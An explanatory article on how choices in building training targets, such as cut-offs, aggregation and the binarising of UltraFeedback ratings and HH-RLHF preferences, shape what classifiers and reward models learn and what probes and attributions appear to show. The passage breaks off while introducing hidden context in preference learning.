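# How the construction of a training target shapes what a model appears to have learned

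## What a training target is and how it gets built

In supervised machine learning, a model learns to predict a value, called the target, from an input. The target might be a diagnosis for a chest X-ray or a mark from one to six for an essay. Some targets are observed more or less directly, such as the price at which a house sold, but many must be computed from other data, such as raw ratings, signal intensities or gene counts. Those data are the source record, and the steps that turn them into a target are the target construction.

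Two people can start from the same source record, make sensible decisions throughout, and end up with different targets. The models they train will then differ, and so may the conclusions drawn from inspecting them. If a network treats two symptoms as interchangeable, that could reflect the illness, a quirk of the network, or where someone set the cutoff on a severity scale.

### Clustering, discretisation and aggregation

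Clustering is one of three operations behind much target construction. An algorithm groups data points by similarity, and the group number then serves as the label. A supermarket could run such an algorithm on its loyalty-card records, get six groups of shoppers, and train a model to predict a new customer's group from her first few purchases. The algorithm would have produced these groups without anyone observing them in the shop, and an analyst would probably have chosen the number six.

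Discretisation divides a graded quantity into a few classes, as a pass mark divides exam scores into pass and fail. Aggregation merges several judgments or criteria into one. A film that every viewer finds passable can end up with three stars, and so can a film that half of them love and half detest.

The operations often run in sequence, and their order can change the resulting label. Suppose three nurses rate a patient's pain at 5, 5 and 10, and the hospital counts anything above 6 as severe. If the hospital averages the ratings before applying the threshold, the patient scores 6.7, which is severe. If it applies the threshold to each rating and then takes a majority vote, the result is "not severe", because two of the three ratings are below the threshold.

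Neither order is wrong. A construction step is an arbitrary choice when other options were equally defensible and no evidence decided between them. A labelling error differs because it has a correct answer. If the third nurse meant to type 1 but typed 10, anyone can correct the label by asking the nurse. Asking can't settle an arbitrary choice. Two hospitals can each apply their own rule without error and still give their models different labels for the same patient.

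### How data scientists settle on a target

Little has been documented about how people make these decisions at work. For *Measurement as Bricolage*, Guerdan, Saxena and colleagues (2025) interviewed fifteen data scientists, eight in education and seven in healthcare, for about an hour each between September and December 2023. Participants talked through a past project and then reasoned about an invented one. "Bricolage" is the anthropologist Claude Lévi-Strauss's word for making do with the materials at hand, and it fits what the participants described. They began with the data they had and rearranged them until the result looked good enough. They seldom designed a measurement first and then collected data for it.

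Participants weighed five criteria: validity (how well the target captures the concept the project is about), predictive performance, simplicity, portability to other institutions, and the resources the target would need. They accepted an imperfect match to the concept if it made the target simpler or less resource-intensive, but several kept hard cut-offs for predictive performance. One used a threshold of 0.7 on AU-ROC, the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, to decide whether a project should go ahead. They probably treated the two criteria differently partly because validity isn't measured by a single number, as performance is.

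Participants sometimes replaced a target that proved hard to predict, a strategy that Guerdan and colleagues call swapping. One participant who wanted to predict complications of diabetes switched from a cardiovascular outcome, which the model predicted badly, to a measure of kidney function. The model performed better partly because its inputs included kidney biomarkers closely related to the new outcome. The participant accepted this because the project was meant to demonstrate a method, but would have worried more about a model meant for patients.

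Other targets were borrowed from earlier work or built by combining measures. One participant, working on university admissions, proposed to predict whether a student's college grade average would exceed 3.0, because other teams had used that cutoff. Sharing a cutoff makes results comparable, but it doesn't show that 3.0 divides students better than 2.9 or 3.2. Another participant built a target for "work ethic" by predicting school grades from standardised test scores and treating grades below the prediction as a sign of poor work ethic. The labels were associated with later graduation and retention, but illness or a part-time job could also pull grades below the prediction, and would presumably affect graduation too.

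Errors and choices can be hard to distinguish in practice. A participant who worked with veterinary records needed a rule for which animals had a given disease, but the vets could not readily state one. So the participant and a vet read clinical notes, looked for animals that the current rule had misclassified, and amended the rule. They repeated this 20 to 30 times, stopping with an accepted error of about 10%. The same revision can correct an error, such as counting a plainly diabetic dog as healthy, and make a choice about where to put borderline dogs, without anyone noticing the difference.

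The interviews covered fifteen people from the researchers' own professional networks, so they cannot show how common any of this is. They do show a pressure that outsiders can easily miss. A team that drops targets when models predict them poorly will tend to end up with targets close to its inputs.

### What the training loss can reward

Write s for the source record, g for the construction and t = g(s) for the target. Training adjusts a model f to make the following quantity small, where x is the input:

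average over the training examples of loss(f(x), g(s))

The loss depends on the record s only through the target g(s). If two records give the same target, swapping them leaves the loss unchanged, whatever the model does. With a pass mark of 50, scores of 51 and 99 give the same target, so the loss doesn't reward a model for telling them apart. The pass mark also adds a boundary between 49 and 51, and the loss penalizes confusing those two scores as much as confusing 2 and 99.

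A model trained on many pass/fail examples can recover some of the gradation in the scores. Students whose coursework usually goes with a score of about 55 will sometimes fail, and students whose coursework usually goes with a 90 almost never will, so a well-fitted model assigns the stronger students a higher probability of passing. Far from the passing score, the probabilities are all close to 0 or 1, so they show less of the gradation.

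Training labels can change a network's internal activations even when the distinctions between them are arbitrary. In *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?*, Yang, Steinhardt and Hu (2023) took CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, and randomly split each class into two labels. Early in training, the activations in the network's last layer before the output formed ten groups, matching the real classes. Once the network had fitted its training labels perfectly, the activations separated into twenty groups, with the ten-class pattern still faintly visible.

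No network could predict those coin flips for new photographs, so a test on new data would reveal that the labels were random. Most constructed boundaries, such as a pass mark or a cluster edge, are harder to detect because they follow a rule. The inputs often carry enough information to predict which side of the boundary a case falls on, and when they do, the model also does well on new data.

### Subclasses that survive coarse labels

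The loss scores a model's outputs but does not specify how the network computes them, so a distinction that is not directly rewarded may still be useful in an intermediate step.

Nguyen and Kornblith (2023), in *Probing clustering in neural network representations*, tested this with photographs arranged in a hierarchy. In one dataset, thirteen broad classes each contained four subclasses, and the researchers trained the networks on only the broad labels. They then clustered the internal activations within each broad class and measured how well the clusters matched the true subclasses, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Under the natural hierarchy, where the members of a class look alike, agreement was low but above zero. It rose sharply when they reassigned the subclasses to broad classes at random, so that unrelated things shared a label. Their explanation is that when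 the members of a class have no common appearance, the simplest solution may be to learn separate features for each subclass and combine them at the end.

Yang and colleagues got a stronger result from the same idea. They merged the ten CIFAR-10 classes into five odd pairs, such as airplane with dog, and trained a network on the five labels. By clustering the activations inside each pair and fitting a simple classifier to the clusters, they recovered the original ten classes with 93% accuracy on test images, close to what the same architecture achieves when trained on all ten. The result was weaker with natural groupings. Crabs and lobsters stayed mixed, as did bicycles and motorcycles, although they were separate from buses and trains. The effect appeared in ResNet and DenseNet networks but not in VGG.

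Two theoretical results differ here, seemingly because of their assumptions. Yang and colleagues prove that a small network learns to separate groups that share a label, but they assume the groups have nothing in common. *Why Fine-grained Labels in Pretraining Benefit Generalization?* (2024) assumes that all subclasses of a broad class share some features, and proves that a network trained on coarse labels then learns only those shared features well. The second result agrees with the experiments. A distinction removed from the labels tends to survive in the network when predicting the label requires it. Most sensible groupings put similar things together, which makes the distinction less likely to survive.

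The subclass information that survives may also vary between training runs. Nguyen and Kornblith trained the same architecture several times and found that the runs recovered subclasses about equally well, but the images in each cluster varied a great deal from run to run. The last layers of networks trained on the shuffled classes were an exception.

Coarse labels can also reorganise a network in ways that a loss of detail does not explain. Mehta and Bonner (2026), in *Extremely coarse learning objectives induce human-aligned representations in AI vision models*, built labels from the activations of an already trained image network. They found the directions along which those activations varied most and split the images at the median of each, so that three splits gave eight classes. Networks trained from scratch on as few as eight classes matched or exceeded 1,000-class networks in how closely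 their activations resembled responses in the higher visual areas of humans and macaques. Trimming a 1,000-class network down to its main directions of variation did not reproduce the effect. When the splits came from raw pixels instead, the resemblance fell below that of an untrained network, which is evidence for choosing learned activations over pixels for this purpose.

### Accuracy, probes and attribution

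The usual test of whether a model has learned something general is held-out accuracy, the share of correct predictions on examples that the developers kept out of training. But the test labels are constructed the same way as the training labels, so a model can score very well on a poorly chosen target. Mehta and Bonner measured each network's accuracy on its own classes and found that the differences in accuracy between networks did not resemble the differences in their similarity to the brain.

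A probe is a small classifier or regressor that researchers train on a network's internal activations to see whether they carry some piece of information. If the probe succeeds, the information is there in a form the probe can read, but the network may not use it. Probes also need labels, which someone has to construct. Probe results can differ from those of other measures. In Nguyen and Kornblith's experiments, probe accuracy for subclasses rose almost steadily from early layers to late ones, while cluster quality went up and down.

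Attribution estimates how much each part of an input contributed to a model's output. The simplest version removes one feature and records the change in output. This requires choosing a replacement, such as zero, an average value, or a value from another example. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) survey the main methods and conclude that all of them depend on choices like this. They cite a comparison of six methods in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

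### One score and two cuts

A construction step can change an attribution while the underlying quantity stays fixed. For example, let A and B be two features that are each either present (1) or absent (0), and let the source record be the score A + B. Discretising the score into two classes requires a cut, either between 0 and 1 or between 1 and 2.

| A | B | Score A + B | Label with cut at 1 ("A or B") | Label with cut at 2 ("A and B") |
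|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

Removing A from the input (1,1) lowers the score from 2 to 1. The "A or B" label (cut at 1) stays at 1 because B alone is enough, while the "A and B" label (cut at 2) changes from 1 to 0. An analyst using the raw score would report that the effects of A and B add up. With the cut at 1, the analyst would report that A is redundant, and with the cut at 2, that A and B are jointly necessary. All three reports correctly describe what the analyst tested, and the last two differ only because of the cut.

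The starting point also matters. Adding A at (0,0) changes the "A or B" label but not the "A and B" label, the reverse of the previous pattern. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, find the same logic among the components inside language models, which they sort into AND, OR and ADDER gates. They prove that tests which knock components out of a working run recover AND and ADDER gates completely but miss parts of OR gates. Tests that restore components to a corrupted run recover OR and ADDER gates but miss parts of AND gates. Most methods for finding such circuits knock components out.

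The problem has long been familiar in attribution. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (2017) calls one form of it saturation. Once an output has reached its ceiling, small changes to any single input don't change it, so methods that rely on small changes give no credit to inputs that matter.

More elaborate methods avoid the zero but can hide the label's logic. Shapley values average a feature's effect over every order in which the features could be added. With (0,0) as the reference, A makes the whole difference to the "A or B" label when it is added before B and none when it is added after. The reverse is true for the "A and B" label. The average is one half in both cases, so two labels with different logic get identical attributions. Removing A from (1,1) under each cut tells them apart, since only the "A and B" label flips, but an analyst can try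 both cuts only if someone saved the score.

### Reward models and the scores they leave open

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is one method for turning a raw language model into a usable assistant. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect people's preferences between answers and use them to train a reward model, which gives any answer a single score. Finally, they train the language model to produce answers that score highly. Developers now combine RLHF with other kinds of training, including reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check.

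The reward model's target is a preference label, which records which of two answers to the same prompt was preferred. Developers may derive such labels from other records, and their choices in setting up the data "determine which distinctions the reward model can learn", according to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a monograph on deep learning theory. A rater who prefers one of two answers to a medical question might have valued its caution or its brevity, but the label is the same in both cases.

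To get from comparisons to scores, most reward models use the Bradley–Terry formula. If answers A and B have scores r_A and r_B, then

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, a one-point lead gives 0.73, and a two-point lead gives 0.88. The loss for each comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability the formula assigns to the winning answer, so training raises the winner's score relative to the loser's.

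The probability and the loss depend only on the difference between the two scores. Adding any constant c to both changes neither, because (r_A + c) − (r_B + c) is still r_A − r_B. Since each comparison stays within one prompt, c can be different for every prompt. Suppose the answers to one prompt score 2 and 1, and the answers to another score 0.5 and −0.5. Adding 3 to the second prompt's scores gives 3.5 and 2.5, and the model fits the preference data exactly as well as before. But the two highest-scoring answers of the four, which both came from the first prompt, now both come from the second. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical survey with the same title as Lambert's book, notes that the usual remedies are to fix the scale by a convention or to read the scores only as rankings and comparisons.

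The free constant still carries information. *Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) took six open reward models and subtracted from each answer's score the average score of separate reference answers to the same prompt, which leaves rankings within a prompt unchanged. It then selected the top-scoring 30% of answers from a pool spanning many prompts and checked how helpful human raters had found them, on a scale from 0 to 4. The subtraction lowered the ratings of the selected answers for all six models, by 0.15, 0.26 and 0.33 points for the three whose training used pairwise preferences. Those models had learned something about which prompts tended to have good answers, even though a pairwise loss doesn't directly reward this. Image networks can similarly separate subclasses that their labels merged.

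Training explicitly for that information worked better than leaving the model to pick it up. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski also trained small reward models on graded ratings, with and without a loss term that tied each prompt's average score to its average human rating. At the larger of the two sizes, the model with the term selected answers rated 0.12 points higher across prompts. It was slightly worse at ranking answers to the same prompt, putting 75.3% of pairs in the right order, compared with 76.1% for the model without the term. Standard reward-model benchmarks measure only this second kind of ranking.

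## Graded ratings turned into chosen and rejected answers

Many preference labels are derived from more detailed data. UltraFeedback, a widely used open dataset for training chat models, started as numerical ratings, which different teams have turned into different sets of chosen and rejected answers. The ratings are public, so anyone can check which answers switched between chosen and rejected from one version to another. In one case, developers trained the same model on two versions.

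### What GPT-4 recorded

For *UltraFeedback*, Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023) collected 63,967 prompts from six public datasets. For each prompt, they picked four models at random from a pool of 17 and had each write an answer. GPT-4 then judged the 255,864 answers in two separate ways.

GPT-4 saw all four answers to a prompt together and rated each from 1 to 5 on helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness and instruction-following. Truthfulness here means that the content is correct, and honesty means that the answer admits uncertainty where it should. Separately, GPT-4 saw one answer at a time, wrote a critique as a tutor might, and gave the answer an overall score of up to 10. The source record for one prompt therefore holds sixteen ratings and four overall scores, and no formula connects the two sets of numbers.

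Cui and colleagues trained one reward model on the average of UltraFeedback's four ratings and another on its overall score, adding the same preference data from other sources to both. Across four sets of human preferences, the first model predicted the preferred answer 71.0% of the time and the second 69.9%. Most of the difference came from a single test set. Cui and colleagues suggest that the first model did better because rating separate qualities is more precise, or because seeing the answers side by side kept GPT-4's standards consistent. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations, because the two scores differ in both respects. UltraFeedback supplied less than half of the training pairs, which probably reduced any difference between the models.

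### One pair from four answers

In *Zephyr*, Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues (2023) trained Zephyr-7B, a small chat model from Hugging Face, with direct preference optimization (DPO). DPO adjusts a language model on pairs of chosen and rejected answers without first training a separate reward model. For each prompt, they took the highest-scoring of four answers as the chosen one and picked the rejected one at random from the other three. They did this instead of always rejecting the lowest-scoring answer because they wanted more variety and a harder training task.

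Four answers can form six pairs, and this rule keeps only one of them. The label is the same whether the rejected answer is a close runner-up or the worst of the four.

Accounts differ on which score the rule used. Tunstall and colleagues say they chose the answer with the "highest mean score", which sounds like the average of the four ratings. But according to Argilla, a data annotation company that examined the data, Zephyr's pairs came from the overall score. Later work has used both scores. *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice for Direct Preference Optimization-based LM Alignment?* (2025) describes the binarised dataset as built from the overall score, while *Alignment Data Map for Efficient Preference Data Selection and Diagnosis* (2025) averages the four ratings.

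### A fault in the scores and a new rule

Argilla found a more serious problem by sorting the chosen answers by score and reading the ones at the top. Some had an overall score of 10 but scathing critiques. According to Argilla's *Model Card for Notus 7B v1*, the team found hundreds of such cases, reported the bug, and narrowed it to about 2,000 examples. This was a labelling error in the ordinary sense, since the critiques showed that the scores were wrong.

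Before a corrected dataset was available, Argilla rebuilt the pairs from the average of the four ratings and trained a new model, Notus-7B, with Zephyr's recipe and starting point. The chosen answer differed from Zephyr's in about half the cases.

The error can't account for a change that large. Each faulty score could alter the chosen answer for at most one prompt, so 2,000 of them could affect at most about 3% of the 64,000 prompts. Nearly all the other changes must have come from replacing one reasonable score with another. Ties probably contributed, because both scores are coarse and several answers to a prompt can share the top score. Argilla left open which score would work better once the error was fixed.

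The trained models differed much less than their labels did:

| Benchmark | Zephyr-7B (overall score) | Notus-7B (average rating) |
|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval, win rate | 90.60% | 91.42% |
| MT-Bench, out of 10 | 7.34 | 7.30 |
| ARC, science questions | 62.03 | 64.59 |
| MMLU, academic subjects | 61.07 | 63.03 |
| GSM8K, school mathematics | 12.74 | 15.16 |
| TruthfulQA, common misconceptions | 57.45 | 54.37 |

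The 0.82-point difference on AlpacaEval, which Argilla highlighted, is smaller than the standard error of 1.03 that Tunstall and colleagues report for Zephyr's score. The changes on the academic tests are larger, but with only one model of each kind, it is hard to know how much of them would recur in a second training run. The TruthfulQA scores are unreliable for both models because UltraFeedback contains prompts from that test.

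The differences may be small because, when two scores disagree about the best of four answers, both candidates are usually good. Alternatively, these benchmarks may not measure what changed. GPT-4 judges the answers in both AlpacaEval and MT-Bench and also supplied the ratings behind both sets of labels, so neither test would show a preference specific to GPT-4.

### One pair under several rules

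Suppose GPT-4 rates two answers to the same prompt as follows:

| | Helpfulness | Honesty | Truthfulness | Instruction-following | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 5 | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4.0 |
| Answer B | 4 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 4.5 |

A developer who compares average ratings marks B as chosen. A second, who wants a helpful assistant, compares only the helpfulness ratings and marks A as chosen. A third, worried about noisy labels, keeps only pairs whose averages differ by at least one point, and so drops this pair.

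The plain average is itself a choice of weights. Let w be the combined weight of helpfulness and instruction-following, split equally between them, and let honesty and truthfulness share the remaining 1 − w. A leads by one point on each of the first two qualities and trails by two on each of the others, so its weighted average minus B's is

w − 2(1 − w) = 3w − 2

A wins whenever w is above two-thirds. The plain average sets w to one-half, but GPT-4's ratings give no reason to prefer one-half to 0.7. If a researcher finds that a reward model trained on such pairs puts accuracy ahead of helpfulness, this weight may be part of the explanation.

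The one-point rule also tends to remove pairs that involve a trade-off and keep those where one answer is better on every quality. When an answer is better on some qualities and worse on others, the differences partly cancel in the average, so the pair is less likely to meet the minimum gap. The resulting labels look cleaner, but they provide little information about which quality should take priority.

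The choice of rejected answer can matter more than Notus's results might suggest. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) compares several pairing rules on UltraFeedback's prompts, using newly generated answers. The dataset's own rule raised a chat model's mean score on four benchmarks by 0.036 on a scale from 0 to 1. A rule called MaxMin, which pairs the best answer with the worst, raised it by 0.111. Most of the extra gain came on AlpacaEval 2, while the score on following precise instructions fell slightly. Another rule, DeltaQwen, gave the chat model the largest gain in the comparison, 0.137, but gave a reward model the smallest, 0.100, compared with 0.287 for the dataset's own rule.

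### A safety scorer that disagrees with the labels

Safety is not one of the four rated qualities. Cui and colleagues did not deliberately include safety-oriented conversations, and Tunstall and colleagues warn that they did not consider whether Zephyr gives harmful answers. Training on the labels could still affect how a model handles a risky request if the more helpful answer is also the more dangerous one.

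*Helpful or Safe?*, a paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), tests for such an effect by re-scoring 500 random pairs from the binarised dataset. Skywork-Reward-V2-8B, a general-purpose reward model trained without UltraFeedback, scored the chosen answer higher in 73.0% of pairs. ArmoRM-8B, another general-purpose reward model, did so in 74.6%. The third scorer was a component of ArmoRM that predicts safety judgments from a separate dataset, BeaverTails. It scored the chosen answer higher in only 45.2% of pairs, below the 50% expected from guessing (p = 0.033). The researchers conclude that the labels are consistent with a particular compromise between helpfulness and safety rather than a universal notion of quality.

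The two general scores are about as high as one could expect. Even Hugging Face's *zephyr-7b-dpo-qlora*, which was trained on these labels, ranks the chosen answer higher in only 74.2% of held-out pairs. The remaining quarter probably includes many near-ties and inconsistent ratings, so disagreement with the labels on those pairs is weak evidence of a different standard of quality.

The safety result is harder to interpret because the scorer may be unreliable on this material. BeaverTails concerns harmful content, whereas UltraFeedback contains many ordinary questions and language exercises for which neither answer is likely to be dangerous. A scorer with nothing relevant to detect would agree with the labels about half the time, which alone would explain most of the drop from 74% to 45%.

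It would not readily explain a result below 50%, but the shortfall is small. The scorer agreed with the label on 226 pairs, 24 fewer than the 250 expected from guessing, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 41% to just under 50%. If the scorer guessed on nine pairs in ten and disagreed with the label on the tenth, agreement would be 45%. Those disagreements could reflect real conflicts between helpfulness and safety, or they could come from a length bias, for instance if GPT-4 rates long answers higher and the safety scorer rates them lower because they have more room for something objectionable. Cui and colleagues list answer length among the possible biases of AI raters.

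These explanations predict different things. If the labels favour helpfulness over safety, the disagreement should occur mostly on prompts where an answer could do harm. Disagreement caused by a length bias would also appear on harmless prompts, and would shrink when the answers are similar in length. An unreliable scorer would do badly even on similar pairs where people agree which answer is safer. The 45.2% figure can't separate these possibilities, but it does show that the labels are a poor guide to what this scorer measures.

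Even if the researchers are right, binarising the ratings is only part of the cause. GPT-4 never rated safety, so a developer who kept all sixteen ratings still couldn't weigh safety directly against helpfulness. That omission comes from the label schema, the categories and instructions that GPT-4 received.

### Where the strength of a preference goes

Binarising also discards how much better the chosen answer was. In the example above, B's half-point lead produces the same label as a four-point lead would.

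A reward model still gives the two answers scores with some gap between them, and it is tempting to read that gap as the strength of the preference. Let d be the chosen answer's score minus the rejected answer's. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the loss for the pair is

loss = log(1 + exp(−d))

The loss is 0.69 when d is 0, 0.31 when d is 1, 0.05 when d is 3 and 0.002 when d is 6. It keeps falling as d grows and never reaches a minimum. If a pair always has the same label and nothing in similar pairs contradicts it, training can always reduce the loss further by widening the gap. The final gap depends on how long training runs, how large its steps are, and whether the developer penalises large scores.

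Repeated comparisons with mixed results would set a finite target for the gap. If the chosen answer won three comparisons out of four, the average loss would be lowest at d = log(0.75/0.25), or about 1.1, and would rise if the gap grew wider. In a dataset with one verdict per pair, the loss keeps falling as the gap widens.

In practice one model has to score thousands of pairs, and conflicting labels on similar pairs keep many score gaps from growing. The size of a gap therefore mainly reflects how predictable the label is, which can differ from how strongly raters preferred the chosen answer. For example, a model can learn a large gap for tidier formatting if it wins every time, even by a small margin, and may learn almost no gap for a serious factual error that it seldom detects.

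The same reasoning applies to DPO because its loss has the same form. Its implicit score for an answer is a constant times the log of the ratio of the answer's current probability under the model to its probability before DPO training. Widening the gap between the chosen and rejected answers' scores therefore means moving the model further from its starting point, whether GPT-4 rated the chosen answer slightly better or far better.

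### Margins, soft labels and ratings

Several methods try to restore the strength of each preference, provided that someone recorded it. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes three common changes to the loss. In the table, σ(d) is the Bradley–Terry probability for a score gap of d, and m and p are numbers the developer assigns to each level of preference. The last column follows from the formulas.

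| Loss | Formula | Best gap for a pair always labelled the same way |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | −log σ(d) | No limit |
| Margin | −log σ(d − m) | No limit |
| Scaled | −m log σ(d) | No limit |
| Soft label | −p log σ(d) − (1 − p) log σ(−d) | log(p/(1 − p)) |

A margin favors a wider gap when the preference is stronger. Meta tried margins of 3, 2, 1 and 0 for Llama 2, and Cui and colleagues used the difference between ratings, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. Scaling the loss has the same effect as repeating strongly preferred pairs in the training data. Both methods widen the gap more for strong preferences but let it keep growing, whereas soft labels give it a finite target. With p set to 0.95 for the strongest preferences and 0.65 for the weakest, the loss is lowest at gaps of about 2.9 and 0.6. The developer chooses these values of p, so the preference strengths that the model learns depend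 partly on that choice.

Regression trains the model to predict each answer's rating, so it doesn't need pairs. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2025) collected both ratings and preferences for the same answers, to compare regression fairly with Bradley–Terry training. People rated two answers to each prompt, then chose between them and said whether the winner was slightly better, better or much better. The researchers trained reward models on each kind of data and tested them on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 comparisons.

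| Training method | RewardBench overall | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regression on helpfulness | 93.0 | 94.6 | 95.8 |
| Plain Bradley–Terry | 91.5 | 90.5 | 97.9 |
| Margin | 91.5 | 94.6 | 94.8 |
| Scaled | 92.7 | 93.2 | 96.0 |
| Regression, then scaled | 93.7 | 94.3 | 96.7 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that the format matters little as long as the loss uses the strength of preference. The overall scores for regression and scaling support this, since they differ by only 0.3 points, or about nine comparisons. Although the plain and margin models tie overall, the margin model is 4.1 points better on safety and 3.1 points worse on reasoning, so a reader who saw only the overall scores would miss the margin's effect.

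The advantage also faded when Wang and colleagues used the three pairwise losses to train a chat model with DPO. The AlpacaEval 2 scores were 40.4, 41.1 and 41.0, with standard errors of about 1.7.

Regression makes the scores easier to interpret. Its predictions mostly stayed within the 0-to-4 range of the ratings, where 4 means perfectly helpful. Wang and colleagues' best Bradley–Terry model scored the benchmark's answers from −33.5 to 2.65, and a score on that scale doesn't correspond to a particular level of helpfulness on its own.

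### Thresholds learned from the data

An ordinal model treats "slightly better", "better" and "much better" as ordered categories, without assuming that the steps between them are equal. Afsharrad and colleagues apply this idea to the gap between two answers' scores. Their model learns thresholds along with the scores, and a score gap that falls between two neighbouring thresholds corresponds to one level of preference. The developer therefore doesn't have to decide how large a score gap "much better" should correspond to.

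The size of the scores remains arbitrary, though. Afsharrad and colleagues prove that if a model already places every training pair between the right thresholds, multiplying all scores and thresholds by the same number above 1 lowers the loss further. They prevent runaway growth by penalising large thresholds, and the strength of that penalty is another training setting. The thresholds provide a unit for measuring the gap between two scores. A gap of 2 is uninformative alone, but it can be interpreted if it lies beyond the threshold for "much better".

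On held-out pairs, the version the researchers preferred predicted the exact level of preference 29.7% of the time and came within one level 72.5% of the time. Models trained with margins, scaling or soft labels, with thresholds fitted afterwards, reached at best 16.1% and 48.7% on the same two measures. The strength of preference was hard to recover once training had finished without it.

The evidence that ordinal training also picks the better answer more often is mixed. With the language model Llama-3.1-8B and the HelpSteer2 data, it averaged 84.3% on RewardBench, against 80.2% for margins and 75.7% for scaling. But it had the best average in only three of the six combinations of language model and dataset. Margins beat scaling in the first comparison, but Wang and colleagues found the reverse with a much larger model, so neither result safely supports a general ranking of the methods.

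Afsharrad and colleagues also report that the average score gap in wrongly ranked pairs fell by 87% relative to plain Bradley–Terry training, from 3.83 to 0.50. This comparison is doubtful because the two models have different scales and the penalty on thresholds limits the scale of only one, so some of the drop may come from smaller scores overall. The number of errors, which doesn't depend on scale, fell from 433 to 282.

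*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) applies the categories to individual answers. The model gives each answer a probability for every possible rating, and the chance that answer A beats answer B is the chance that a rating drawn for A exceeds one drawn for B. The ratings are bounded, but the preference label still doesn't determine where on the scale they belong. Once every likely rating for A is above every likely rating for B, the loss is zero, whether the answers are excellent and good or mediocre and terrible.

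The researchers therefore also labeled some of the answers good, normal or bad, which tied the ratings to an absolute standard. Average accuracy across four benchmarks barely changed, going from 74.2 to 73.9 for a model with 32 billion parameters and from 73.1 to 73.8 for one with 72 billion. These benchmarks mostly test rankings, so an improvement in the absolute scores might not show up in the results.

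### Rating answers or choosing between them

All these methods take the human or GPT-4 judgments as given, but those judgments also depend on how they are collected. In Wang and colleagues' data, the difference between two helpfulness ratings correlated strongly with the stated preference (0.90). But among pairs with equal ratings, annotators showed a consistent preference 45.5% of the time. A five-point scale has too few steps to record many small differences. In early experiments, Wang and colleagues also found that Bradley–Terry models did worse when trained on preferences computed from ratings, as UltraFeedback's are, than on preferences that people stated directly.

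Choosing directly between two answers is not necessarily more reliable than deriving a preference from separate ratings. In *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning* (Dsouza and Kovatchev, 2025), 33 annotators from a graduate computer science course judged 720 pairs of answers from an Anthropic dataset, with two annotators for each pair. Each annotator rated the answers one at a time and, on another occasion, chose between the same answers side by side. The two annotators agreed on the preferred answer, or on there being none, for 59% of pairs when they chose directly and 54% when the researchers derived the preference from their ratings. After correction for chance agreement, the figures were nearly equal, at 0.40 and 0.38 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement.

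The same person's ratings and choices matched for only 60% of pairs. Many mismatches involved a tie in one format and a preference in the other, and about 12% of pairs were outright reversals. Dsouza and Kovatchev suggest that the two tasks may measure different things, or different aspects of the same thing. Only about a quarter of the pairs that annotators disagreed on most in one format were also among the most disputed in the other.

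Ordinary inconsistency could also produce some of this, since people asked the same question twice don't always give the same answer. Annotators agreed with themselves across formats somewhat more than they agreed with each other within a single format (0.50 after correction for chance). Measuring the effect of the format itself would require the same people to repeat each task, to show how often their answers change when the question stays the same.

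## Helpfulness and harmlessness judgments pooled into one reward

A developer who averages GPT-4's four ratings chooses the weights and can change them. Other preference datasets combine different standards less openly. If some raters pick the more helpful answer and others pick the less harmful one, training a single reward model on all their choices determines how it trades one standard against the other. Anthropic's HH-RLHF ("helpful and harmless") dataset is a well-studied example.

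### Two tasks in one dataset

Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gave crowdworkers two tasks. For the helpfulness data, workers asked a chatbot for help with things like writing or planning, and at each turn picked the more helpful and honest of two answers. For the harmlessness data, they tried to provoke the chatbot into planning a bank robbery or using abusive language, and picked the more harmful answer, but the dataset marks the other answer as preferred. Bai and colleagues mostly let the workers decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant.

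Each helpfulness or harmlessness comparison consists of a conversation, two answers and a label. *Constitutional AI* (2022), a later Anthropic paper, describes "helpful" models trained on the helpfulness comparisons alone and "HH" models trained on both kinds. The input to a reward model trained on both kinds doesn't include which question the worker was answering.

The proportion of helpfulness to harmlessness comparisons acts as a weight, and published figures for it differ. Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024) audited the dataset in *Beyond the Safety Bundle* and put the helpfulness part at about 73%. *Parameter Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) counts 44,000 helpfulness and 42,000 harmlessness comparisons, which is close to an even split. Bai and colleagues collected their data in three rounds, and this second count probably leaves out some of those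 rounds.

The harmlessness labels record only which of two answers was worse. Chehbouni and colleagues read about 4,200 of the answers marked as harmless and judged 43.7% to be harmful, preferred only because the alternative was worse. Another 44.5% were harmless because the chatbot had failed, for instance by repeating the question or producing nonsense. Only the remaining 11.8% were proper refusals or explanations of why the request was a problem, and the labels don't distinguish them from the rest.

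### Hidden context

In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) treat HH-RLHF as one instance of a general problem they call hidden context, which is anything that affects a rater's choice but that the reward model doesn't receive as input. In HH-RLHF, it is the question the worker was answering. Elsewhere, it could be the rater's identity, the day of the week, or a lapse of attention.

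Let u(a, z) be the value of answer a in hidden context z. In any one context, the rater picks the answer with the higher value. The training data reveal only an average over contexts:

p(a, b) = the share of contexts in which u(a, z) > u(b, z), with ties counting as half

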